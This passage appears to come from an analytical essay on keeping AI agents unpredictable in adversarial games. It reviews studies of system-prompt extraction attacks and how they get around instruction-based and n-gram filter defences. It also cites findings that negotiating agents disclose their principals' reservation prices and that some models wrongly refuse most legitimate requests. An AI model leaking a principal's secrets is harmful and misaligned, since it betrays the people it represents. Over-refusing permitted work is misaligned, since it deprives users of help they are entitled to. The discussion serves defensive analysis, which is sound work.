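In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of ten repeated requests produced consistent text and two researchers agreed it was genuine. Overall, 89 per cent of the applications leaked their prompts, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81 to 93.5 per cent.

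About 52 per cent of the developers whose applications leaked had included an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 136 secure applications had such an instruction, but even if all of them did, about 80 per cent of the applications with one would still have leaked.

Other results suggest that the leaked information is often vague. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent to question 41 commercial models, and the agent learned which approaches worked on each. They report success with all 41, and 33 described their instructions after a single direct question. But for most models they didn't know the true prompt, so "success" meant that repeated attempts gave similar answers. Only 2 per cent of the recovered prompts were word for word. Another 29 per cent were detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68 per cent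 contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines. A guideline such as "be helpful and honest" would not help an opponent in matching pennies predict the model's choice.

Extracting an agent's prompt is also harder when the prompt is long and outsiders see only what the agent does. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that an established attack recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and even less when the service showed only its final answer. They then designed an attack that rebuilds a prompt section by section. On six agents that operate phones, websites and computers, the rebuilt prompts matched the originals' wording 12.2 per cent better on average than those from earlier attacks, and the agents' behaviour 34.3 per cent better.

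An opponent has very little opportunity for an extraction attack on an agent that can only reply "Head" or "Tail", and must instead use the agent's past moves to rule out possible secrets. An agent that negotiates, answers questions or explains its moves is much more exposed to extraction attacks.

### Prompts that were public from the start

Some developers publish their prompts. xAI put Grok's system prompt on GitHub, and Zheng and colleagues used it to check their method, which produced a text with a similarity to the original of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Anyone can read the prompts of two command-line programs, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in their source code. Outsiders recovered parts of the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by decompiling the software.

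A published prompt, however long or unusual, gives an agent no private type. The principal can add a private instruction, but only the addition is secret. Updating the prompt without announcing it may help a little. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3, a version of its prompt was already public. Their extractions consistently lacked three of that version's sentences and contained a new one, and they thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime. The rest was nearly the same, so someone with the old version could still have predicted any choice that didn't depend on those four sentences.

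### Why an opponent doesn't need the exact words

In matching pennies, the opponent needs only the part of the prompt that determines which face the agent will show. Suppose one sentence in a 1,000-word prompt tells the agent to show Head whenever it is unsure. An opponent who learns only that the principal leans towards Head can win every round in which the agent is unsure, but would learn nothing about the move from the other 999 words.

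In the earlier notation, the agent's action is f(x, z), where x is the private prompt and z is the public input. The opponent doesn't need x itself. Any text x′ will do if

f(x′, z) = f(x, z)

for the inputs that come up in play. If many prompts lead to the same action, there are many such texts, and a rough paraphrase is likely to be one of them.

Measures of textual similarity can be misleading about how well a prompt has been reconstructed. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarize them. A reconstruction that told the agent to refuse to do each of these things scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap. Another, which described the task correctly but in different words and a different format, scored 27. An opponent relying on the first reconstruction would predict the opposite of what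 the agent does.

The opponent also needs the right f, because different models may respond differently to the same prompt. Finding it may not be hard. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 services using six models, ran each recovered prompt on all six, and chose the model whose replies most resembled the service's. They identified the correct model 72 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

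A paraphrase of the prompt helps an opponent much less if the agent's action depends on exact characters, as when the agent shows Head if the codes of 20 private characters have an even sum. If the opponent reconstructs the characters and gets the parity of each code right with probability 0.9, independently, it gains only 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01 units a round. A private string used this way is safer than a private preference if the opponent's copy of the prompt is imperfect, but neither protects the agent against an opponent with an exact copy.

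### Agents that disclose what their principals want

In a negotiation, the most valuable secret is often the reservation price, the worst price at which the principal would still accept a deal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how often agents disclose it. Seventeen open-weight models each negotiated refunds, bills, sales and similar matters in 1,435 simulated scenarios. Depending on the model, the agent told the other side its principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, with a median of 33 per cent. In one case, an agent asked for a $165 credit but threatened to complain to the authorities if it got less than $145, and it got exactly $145.

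Liu measured the loss from disclosure on a scale where a deal at the principal's limit scores 0 and the best deal a faithful agent could reach scores 1. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but scored 0.00 when Liu added only a sentence stating its limit. Adding a similar sentence to the first messages of two language models lowered their scores by about 0.3. That comparison covers only negotiations that reached a deal both with and without the added sentence, and in which the model hadn't disclosed the limit on its own. These are worst-case losses because the simulated counterparty always exploited a limit it had heard, which Liu notes current language models often fail to do.

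The counterparty seldom had to ask for private information. When it did probe, agents disclosed their limits only about one percentage point more often than when it cooperated. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a work on training agents to protect their principals, describes a similar pattern in which the agent made a legitimate request and leaked a private fact by offering it as unrequested support.

Agents can also reveal a preference without stating it. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), an agent selling a used car tells the buyer that the owner "seems pretty motivated", which suggests that she will accept less. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in negotiations among several agents, counts hints as partial leaks, which can do as much harm as full disclosure.

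Li and Shi tested 13 models and found that keeping secrets often meant refusing legitimate requests as well. On new test cases, the nine models that were fairly selective about what they refused leaked a withheld fact 18 per cent of the time and wrongly refused 9 per cent of the time. Three others leaked only 1 per cent of the time but wrongly refused 82 per cent of the time. Li and Shi tried a prompt containing seven rules about loyalty and a method for training smaller models, but neither eliminated the trade-off between leaking and refusing.

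Even an agent that says nothing about its principal reveals information through its offers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation test, instructs a buying agent to infer the seller's hidden type from the seller's price changes and language. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that encrypting the principal's constraints doesn't prevent such inference. Its proposed defence adds random noise to the offers, in amounts that vary with the stage of the negotiation. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this made an adversary's inferences 43 to 50 per cent less accurate. The agent thus protects its private preference with explicit randomization, which a purified strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

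### Instructions and filters

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to disclose its prompt. A variant, the sandwich defence, puts such warnings before and after the prompt (*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2025, describes both). Zheng and colleagues tested instructions on four models that were current in January 2026, using prompts they knew. The average similarity between the recovered and true prompts was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with a simple instruction, though Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it. A long instruction that described known attacks and how to respond to them reduced the average to 0.587.

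Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures. They found that early in a reply, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input shift away from the defensive instruction and towards the attacker's request. To counter this, they added a trained string of numbers after the instruction, which protected prompts about as well as the best existing defences and interfered less with the application's normal work.

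Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt from reaching the user. It completely stopped their original attack on the three models they report, including GPT-4. They then asked models to disguise the prompt in a reversible way. The filter still stopped almost every attempt on Alpaca-7B, but they recovered between 68 and 80 per cent of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, which was better at following the request. More capable models may therefore be harder to protect with filters.

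A filter that looks for the prompt's wording won't catch a paraphrase, and in matching pennies it would have to catch every hint about a single bit. If the filter blocks only replies that name the face the agent will show, an opponent can learn that face from what is blocked. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes PromptKeeper, a defence that makes such blocking harder to notice by replacing a suspicious reply with one generated from a dummy prompt. The paper also notes that most defences examine one request or reply at a time, so they can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking questions.

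Limits on an agent's actions don't stop it from disclosing private information. Liu added a program that checked one model's binding actions, such as accepting an offer. The program prevented nearly all unauthorized deals but had no effect on disclosure.

### Keeping the secret outside the model

A model can't disclose a text that it has never received. The principal could give the secret to a separate program that the model can't read, and let that program choose the action. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to agents that handle confidential records. When an agent requests a record, a conventional program fetches and encrypts it before the agent receives it, and only people with the right key can read it. In one example, an agent confuses two employees, Aron and Aaron, and sends a manager Aaron's salary instead of Aron's. The mistake reveals nothing,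 because the manager doesn't have the key for Aaron's record.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the agents in 914 scenarios involving requests for data, not games of conflict. The agents reasoned correctly at least 84 per cent of the time, and private data stayed private every time. The privacy guarantee depends on the encryption and the surrounding program, not on the model's judgement, and it covers only data that someone has marked as private.

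The system has one mode in which the agent only passes on encrypted data, and another in which it may compute with unencrypted data before the program encrypts the result. The second mode wouldn't be enough for matching pennies, because the model could disclose the secret while it was working. The program should submit the move directly and not tell the model which face it has chosen until the opponent has moved, since the opponent could otherwise ask the model. It should also answer only once per round, and only for the round in progress, or an opponent could persuade the model to request future moves in advance.

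Even a well-protected secret affects something the opponent sees. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a manager, Alice, who is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either salary, but she can infer from which one she receives whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. To prevent this, the system normally lets people read a result only if they are allowed to see all the data used to produce it.

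Applied strictly, this rule would stop the opponent from seeing the agent's move, because the move depends on the secret. But the system allows approved programs to set their own rules for who can see their results, and a program that plays matching pennies would need such an exception. Each move would then reveal at most one bit of the secret, and only after the opponent had moved.

### What a leak costs in matching pennies

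Suppose an opponent learns an agent's prompt before the round with probability L, and otherwise thinks the agent is equally likely to play Head or Tail. By the earlier gain formula, the agent then loses L units a round on average. The table applies this result to the disclosure rates that Yang and colleagues, Liu, and Li and Shi measured, as if each disclosure had revealed the agent's next move.

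| What leaked | Leak rate | Opponent's chance of guessing right | Agent's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application prompts, most secure platform | 81% | 0.905 | 0.81 |
| Application prompts, least secure platform | 93.5% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Reservation price, lowest rate | 2% | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Reservation price, median model | 33% | 0.665 | 0.33 |
| Reservation price, highest rate | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
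| Withheld facts, selective models | 18% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Withheld facts, models that refuse too much | 1% | 0.505 | 0.01 |

These figures are illustrative, since none of the studies involved matching pennies. The rates for applications assume an opponent who can question the agent repeatedly before playing. A recovered prompt may also be too inaccurate to predict every move. If an opponent recovers the prompt 89 per cent of the time, but running it on the right model predicts the correct face only nine times out of ten, the agent's loss falls from 0.89 to 0.89 × 0.8, or about 0.71.

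Even a low leak rate can cause large losses if the agent keeps the same prompt. Suppose the prompt contains a long random key that determines the face in every round, and the opponent can't work out the key from past moves. Before each round there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent discloses the key. The opponent knows it by round k with probability 1 − 0.98ᵏ, so over 100 rounds the agent loses about 57.5 units on average, compared with 2 units if it used a new, independent key for every round.

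## Choosing between a secret reason and a random draw

A principal that needs an unpredictable agent must choose a source of unpredictability. It can plant a private preference in the agent, give the agent a secret number and a rule for using it, send a fresh secret instruction before each round, or have the agent make a random draw. If the opponent knows nothing about the secret, all four can produce the same action frequencies. The table compares the work they require, their drawbacks, and who can check afterwards that the agent followed its rule.

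| Design | Who does what | Main cost | Who can check it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted preference | The developer draws a taste and builds it into the agent, which acts on it | The agent sometimes picks an action its principal would not | Someone with both the taste and a copy of the agent |
| Rule applied to a secret signal | The principal supplies a secret number and a rule, and the agent applies the rule | Producing the number and keeping it secret | Anyone who learns the rule and the number after play |
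| Fresh secret instruction | The principal picks an action before each round and tells the agent | A message every round, plus a random draw if the principal's wishes don't vary enough | The principal, and others if it keeps a record it can't alter |
| Explicit draw by the agent | The agent calls a random source and follows the result | A random source, and making sure the agent obeys it | Nobody, unless the source leaves a record |

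### Whether a secret instruction only moves the draw

In matching pennies, if the principal doesn't care which face the agent shows, a secret instruction only moves the random draw from the agent to the principal. The principal has to make a new draw each round, because if they choose by habit or intuition, the opponent can study them instead of the agent. Moving the draw may still be worthwhile, because a copy of the agent doesn't contain an instruction that the principal hasn't sent yet.

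The same objection applies to a planted preference, since the developer must draw a different taste for each agent when building it.

The objection fails when the principal's real wishes already vary and the opponent doesn't know them. For example, a dealer might send an agent to one of two auctions each week. A rival takes one unit from the dealer by turning up at the same auction, and loses one unit to the dealer otherwise. Customers' orders make the first auction worth an extra v to the dealer that week, where v is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2 and independent of earlier weeks. The dealer follows this preference, sending the agent to the first auction when v is positive and to the second when it is negative. The rival knows only the distribution of v and so faces even odds, although nobody has made a random draw.

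Here the secret reason is better than a coin. By following its orders, the dealer gains an average of 0.05 a week from v. A coin would send the agent to the first auction half the time whatever the value of v, for an average gain of zero. But if the rival learns the orders with probability L, the dealer's average payoff falls to

0.05 − L.

The coin is therefore better if the orders leak in more than one week out of twenty. In Liu's simulated negotiations, the median model leaked far more often than that.

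The dealer's real preferences may also come in the wrong proportions. Suppose the orders favour the first auction in 70 per cent of weeks. If that is too often, the dealer must sometimes send the agent to the second auction even when the first is slightly better. The dealer can choose those weeks with a cut-off, as Harsanyi's players do, or with a random draw.

### The price of a planted preference

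A planted preference works like the dealer's orders, except that the principal gains nothing when the agent satisfies it. Let u(a) be the principal's expected payoff from action a, given how the opponent is playing, and let η(a) be the planted payoff shock. The agent chooses a over the principal's best action b only if u(a) + η(a) is at least u(b) + η(b), which means that

u(b) − u(a) ≤ η(a) − η(b).

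If every shock is between −ε and ε, the principal loses at most 2ε in any round. If only one action has a shock, as in the matcher–evader game, the principal loses at most ε.

The average loss can be much smaller than the bound. When ε is 0.1, the quarter of evaders that show Head each reduce their principal's expected payoff by about 0.05, so the average loss across all evaders is 0.0125. In ordinary matching pennies, the loss is zero in equilibrium because both actions are equally good for the principal.

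These are losses against an opponent whose play stays fixed. The principal in the matcher–evader game couldn't recover the 0.0125 by removing the taste and having every agent show Tail, because the matcher would then show Tail too and the evader would get nothing. The principal averages slightly more with planted tastes (0.512) than in the original mixed equilibrium (0.5), because the matcher shows Head more often and most evaders show Tail. But this gain depends on the matcher knowing about the tastes and adjusting to them.

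A planted taste is more of a problem outside the game it was designed for. An agent with a taste worth 0.1 for one of two suppliers will pay that supplier up to 0.1 more, even when nobody is trying to predict its choice. A smaller taste reduces this loss, but the agent then needs a more accurate estimate of what its opponents will do.

A private taste gives the agent a strict reason for its choice, which a coin doesn't, but at some loss to the principal. If the taste is so weak that the principal loses almost nothing, the agent has almost no incentive to follow it.

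Whether an agent needs an incentive to follow a random draw depends on how it makes decisions. A simple program that calls a random-number generator will follow the result without one. An agent that reasons about its options, like Foster's language models, may notice that they are equally good and ignore the draw. A clear instruction to follow the draw addresses this problem without distorting the agent's other choices. A planted preference therefore makes sense only if the agent won't reliably obey such an instruction. Even then, the developer has to replace the preference before an opponent can learn it.

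### When randomizing is costly

The comparison so far has assumed that tossing a coin does not lower a player's payoff. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) studied games in which players choose programs and more complex programs can reduce their payoffs. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Using a deterministic program subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, and using one that randomizes subtracts 2. The players have no private information.

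This game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever player 2 does, one of the three fixed actions earns player 1 at least as much on average as any mixture and costs one unit less. Player 1 therefore never randomizes in equilibrium, and neither does player 2. But if both play fixed actions, at least one would do better by switching. The same result holds whenever the three fixed actions cost the same and randomizing costs more.

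Penalizing running time can have the same effect. In a second version, the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty, but later steps do. Fair coin tosses can't give exact thirds in a limited number of steps, so there is again no equilibrium. But a program can come extremely close. It tosses twice, plays rock after two heads, paper after a head and a tail, and scissors after a tail and a head, and starts again after two tails. If it has tossed 10,000 tails in a row, it stops and plays rock. Neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by departing from this rule. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a later version of the paper, makes the general point that an equilibrium can fail to exist merely because the best randomized reply is hard to compute.

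Halpern and Pass also proved that an equilibrium does exist if all computation, including randomization, is free and the game has finitely many types and actions, with computable payoffs and probabilities.

A secret signal can restore the equilibrium in their first example. Each player receives one of three equally likely secret symbols, each standing for an action. If both players follow their symbols, neither can gain by switching, provided that a program that follows its symbol costs the same as one that plays a fixed action. If reading the symbol costs anything extra, the equilibrium disappears again, because a fixed action earns just as much against an unpredictable opponent and costs less.

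A private taste can make up for the payoff lost to this extra computation. Suppose each player has an independent bonus for each of three actions, uniform between −ε and ε, and plays the action with the highest bonus. Each action is then played a third of the time. The highest of the three bonuses averages ε/2, while the bonus for a fixed action averages zero. A player that must look up all three bonuses or none will therefore look them up as long as doing so lowers its payoff by less than ε/2. A payoff shock can thus sustain an equilibrium that a coin or an irrelevant signal could not, because it gives the player a strict incentive. If the tastes are planted, however, the bonus is worth nothing to the principal, who still bears the loss from the extra computation.

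Halpern and Pass's penalty for randomizing is more realistic for people than for software. They suggest that the difficulty of randomizing helps explain why competitors in rock-paper-scissors championships don't choose uniformly at random. For a language-model agent, producing a random bit takes almost no computation compared with generating an answer, and getting the model to use the bit is harder than producing it. Even when randomizing carries a substantial penalty, it can be worthwhile as a precaution. In matching pennies, an agent whose settled plans leak with probability λ should accept any penalty below λ in order to randomize.

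### Tax audits, patrols and pay

Tax authorities use both secret reasons and random draws. A 1980s paper published by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) describes a formula that scores tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. The IRS can then audit as many of the highest-scoring returns as its staff can handle. This rule is deterministic, and its protection comes from secrecy. The U.S. Code lets the government withhold its audit-selection standards if it determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) reproduces IRS legal advice that this covers an individual return's score.

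Unlike a coin, the formula directs audits towards the returns that are most likely to be wrong. But the same secret applies to many returns, so every audit gives taxpayers a clue about it. Anyone who obtained the formula could test a return before filing it, just as an opponent can test moves on a copy of an agent. Outsiders also can't check a secret formula for bias. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Racial Audit Disparities Need Accountability to Be Resolved* argues for publishing audit algorithms for this reason. It compares them with open-source software, which it says doesn't appear to be less secure for being public. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers can fix a software flaw once someone finds it, while a taxpayer can stay just below a published threshold for as long as the IRS uses it.

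The IRS also audits a random sample of returns to measure how well taxpayers comply, and it developed its scoring formula from in-depth audits of an earlier sample. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how the IRS draws the current sample. The IRS divides returns into 88 groups by income and other characteristics and sets a sampling rate for each, which for the 2017 tax year ranged from 1 in 58,692 to 1 in 138. A contractor enters a seed into a program that generates 200 million numbers between 0 and 1. Each return is assigned one of these numbers, and the IRS selects the return if its number is no higher than its group's rate. Every return has some chance of selection, so a taxpayer who knew the scoring formula still couldn't be certain of avoiding an audit.

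*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, notes that limited resources prevent airport police from covering everything, which lets adversaries observe and exploit patterns. The team's ARMOR system has produced random schedules at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how the system places checkpoints on the roads into the airport and chooses routes for dog patrols in the terminals. The software solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the police commit to probabilities first and an attacker of unknown type then responds.

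The officers at a checkpoint don't have to randomize, because they follow a schedule that the ARMOR software draws, which gives them fresh secret instructions. The draw has moved from the officers to the software, as the sceptic would say, but this spares each officer from having to invent unpredictable patrols. The police can also change the schedule to reflect practical constraints or intelligence (Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, 2009). A change prompted by a new tip may be as hard to predict as the draw itself, but regular changes for staff convenience could bring the old patterns back. ARMOR's adoption is evidence that police can work with random schedules, but not that the schedules have prevented attacks.

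Employers can keep pay schemes secret for similar reasons. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part would be tested. In their model, a worker divides his effort between two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. The employer wants both done, but it can't get both types of worker to work on both tasks if it publishes a pay formula that is linear in measured performance, or a menu of such formulas.

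The employer can instead prepare two formulas, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin to decide which applies. A risk-averse worker then insures himself by spreading his effort across both tasks. Suppose one task takes 10 per cent more effort than the other, each formula rewards only one task, and the rate of pay and the worker's coefficient of risk aversion are both 1. Ederer and colleagues' equations imply that he devotes about 60 per cent of his effort to the easier task, instead of all of it. If he is twice as risk-averse, the share falls to 55 per cent. But the employer has to pay him more to accept the risk, so secrecy isn't always worthwhile. The employer does better to publish the formula if it also knows which task is easier, if the worker is too tolerant of risk to balance his effort, or if balance matters little.

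The employer doesn't need to commit to the coin. If it chooses the probabilities at the same time as the worker chooses his effort, the only equilibrium has the same outcome. It can also wait until it has seen the worker's performance and then pay by whichever formula is cheaper. Ederer and colleagues found that this is at least as profitable as the coin, because a worker who concentrates on one task makes it less likely that the employer will reward that task more highly. The employer never randomizes and has a strict reason for its choice, but the worker still can't predict it because it depends on performance measures that contain random errors.

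### Sealing a secret and opening it later

In 2022, the *New York Times* reported that the IRS had selected both former FBI leaders James Comey and Andrew McCabe for its rare random audits. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration then investigated whether the selection had been random. Because the IRS had kept the seeds, a contractor who had played no part in the original selection could rerun the programs for the opening months of each filing season. The programs selected the same returns as before. With a different seed, they selected a different set, which suggests that nobody had written particular taxpayers into the code. The exercise also uncovered an error, dating from 2010, that made the program reuse parts of its list of random numbers.

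But the IRS had later cut each sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000, using new seeds that officials hadn't recorded in advance. TIGTA confirmed that these seeds produced the smaller samples, but did not confirm that officials had chosen them without looking at the results. If the cut treated all returns alike, a given taxpayer in the 2019 sample had a 37 per cent chance of remaining, so an official who wanted to keep that person would have needed to try fewer than three seeds on average. TIGTA found no misconduct. IRS officials acknowledged that they could choose seeds "in a more public fashion", for instance in front of outside witnesses.

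A cryptographic commitment can provide similar evidence without witnesses. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law-review article, compares it to a document in a sealed envelope. The owner of a secret publishes a short string computed from it. The string reveals nothing about the secret, but the owner can later disclose the secret and an opening key, and anyone can check that they match the string. The owner can't substitute a different secret after seeing what happens.

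In matching pennies, the principal could publish the agent's rule and a commitment to a long random key, and have the agent compute each face from the key and the round number. After the last round, the principal reveals the key, and anyone can recompute every face. The principal shouldn't instead publish a digital fingerprint of the word "Head" or "Tail" alone, because the opponent could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* points out the same weakness in fingerprints of Social Security numbers, since there are only a billion numbers to try. Mixing a random secret into the commitment fixes this, so even a deterministic agent needs some randomness to make its choices checkable in this way.

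If the agent uses one key for the whole game, the principal can't reveal it until the end. A verifiable random function removes this delay by producing each output from a secret key, along with a proof that anyone can check using the matching public key. The agent could publish a proof after each move, and the opponent could confirm that the move followed from the key without learning the next move.

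None of this establishes that the key was random, since a principal could generate many keys and keep the one it liked best. To prevent this in an audit, Educated Guesswork suggests building the seed from several parties' numbers. Each party publishes a commitment to its number, and they reveal the numbers only after all the commitments are in. The seed is random if at least one party chooses its number at random and keeps it secret until then. In a game of conflict, the opponent mustn't learn the seed, but it can supply a number after the principal has fixed the agent's key. If the agent's rule has to use that number, the principal can't have chosen the key to produce a particular sequence of moves.

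Some secrets must stay hidden even after someone checks that the rule was followed. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes computer scientist Ed Felten's proposal for airport security, in which officials commit to a random value each morning and reveal it at the end of the day. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post on the same idea, adds a secret list of people whom officials always search, while everyone else has a 5 per cent chance. Travellers could verify that officials had applied the rule correctly to them without learning whether the list or the draw was responsible. The law-review article explains how zero-knowledge proofs make this possible by showing that a committed rule, applied to committed data, produced a committed result, without revealing any of the three. In principle, a developer could use such a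 proof to show that an agent had followed a planted preference that still needed to stay secret.

These methods verify the selection, but not whether people follow it. As Educated Guesswork notes, the IRS could leave a taxpayer off the list or simply not audit someone whom the draw selected. TIGTA found the opposite discrepancy, with no sign of bad faith. The IRS kept auditing 862 taxpayers from the original 2017 sample whom the final draw had excluded, to deal with errors it had already found in their returns. This problem doesn't arise in matching pennies, because the opponent sees which face the agent shows.
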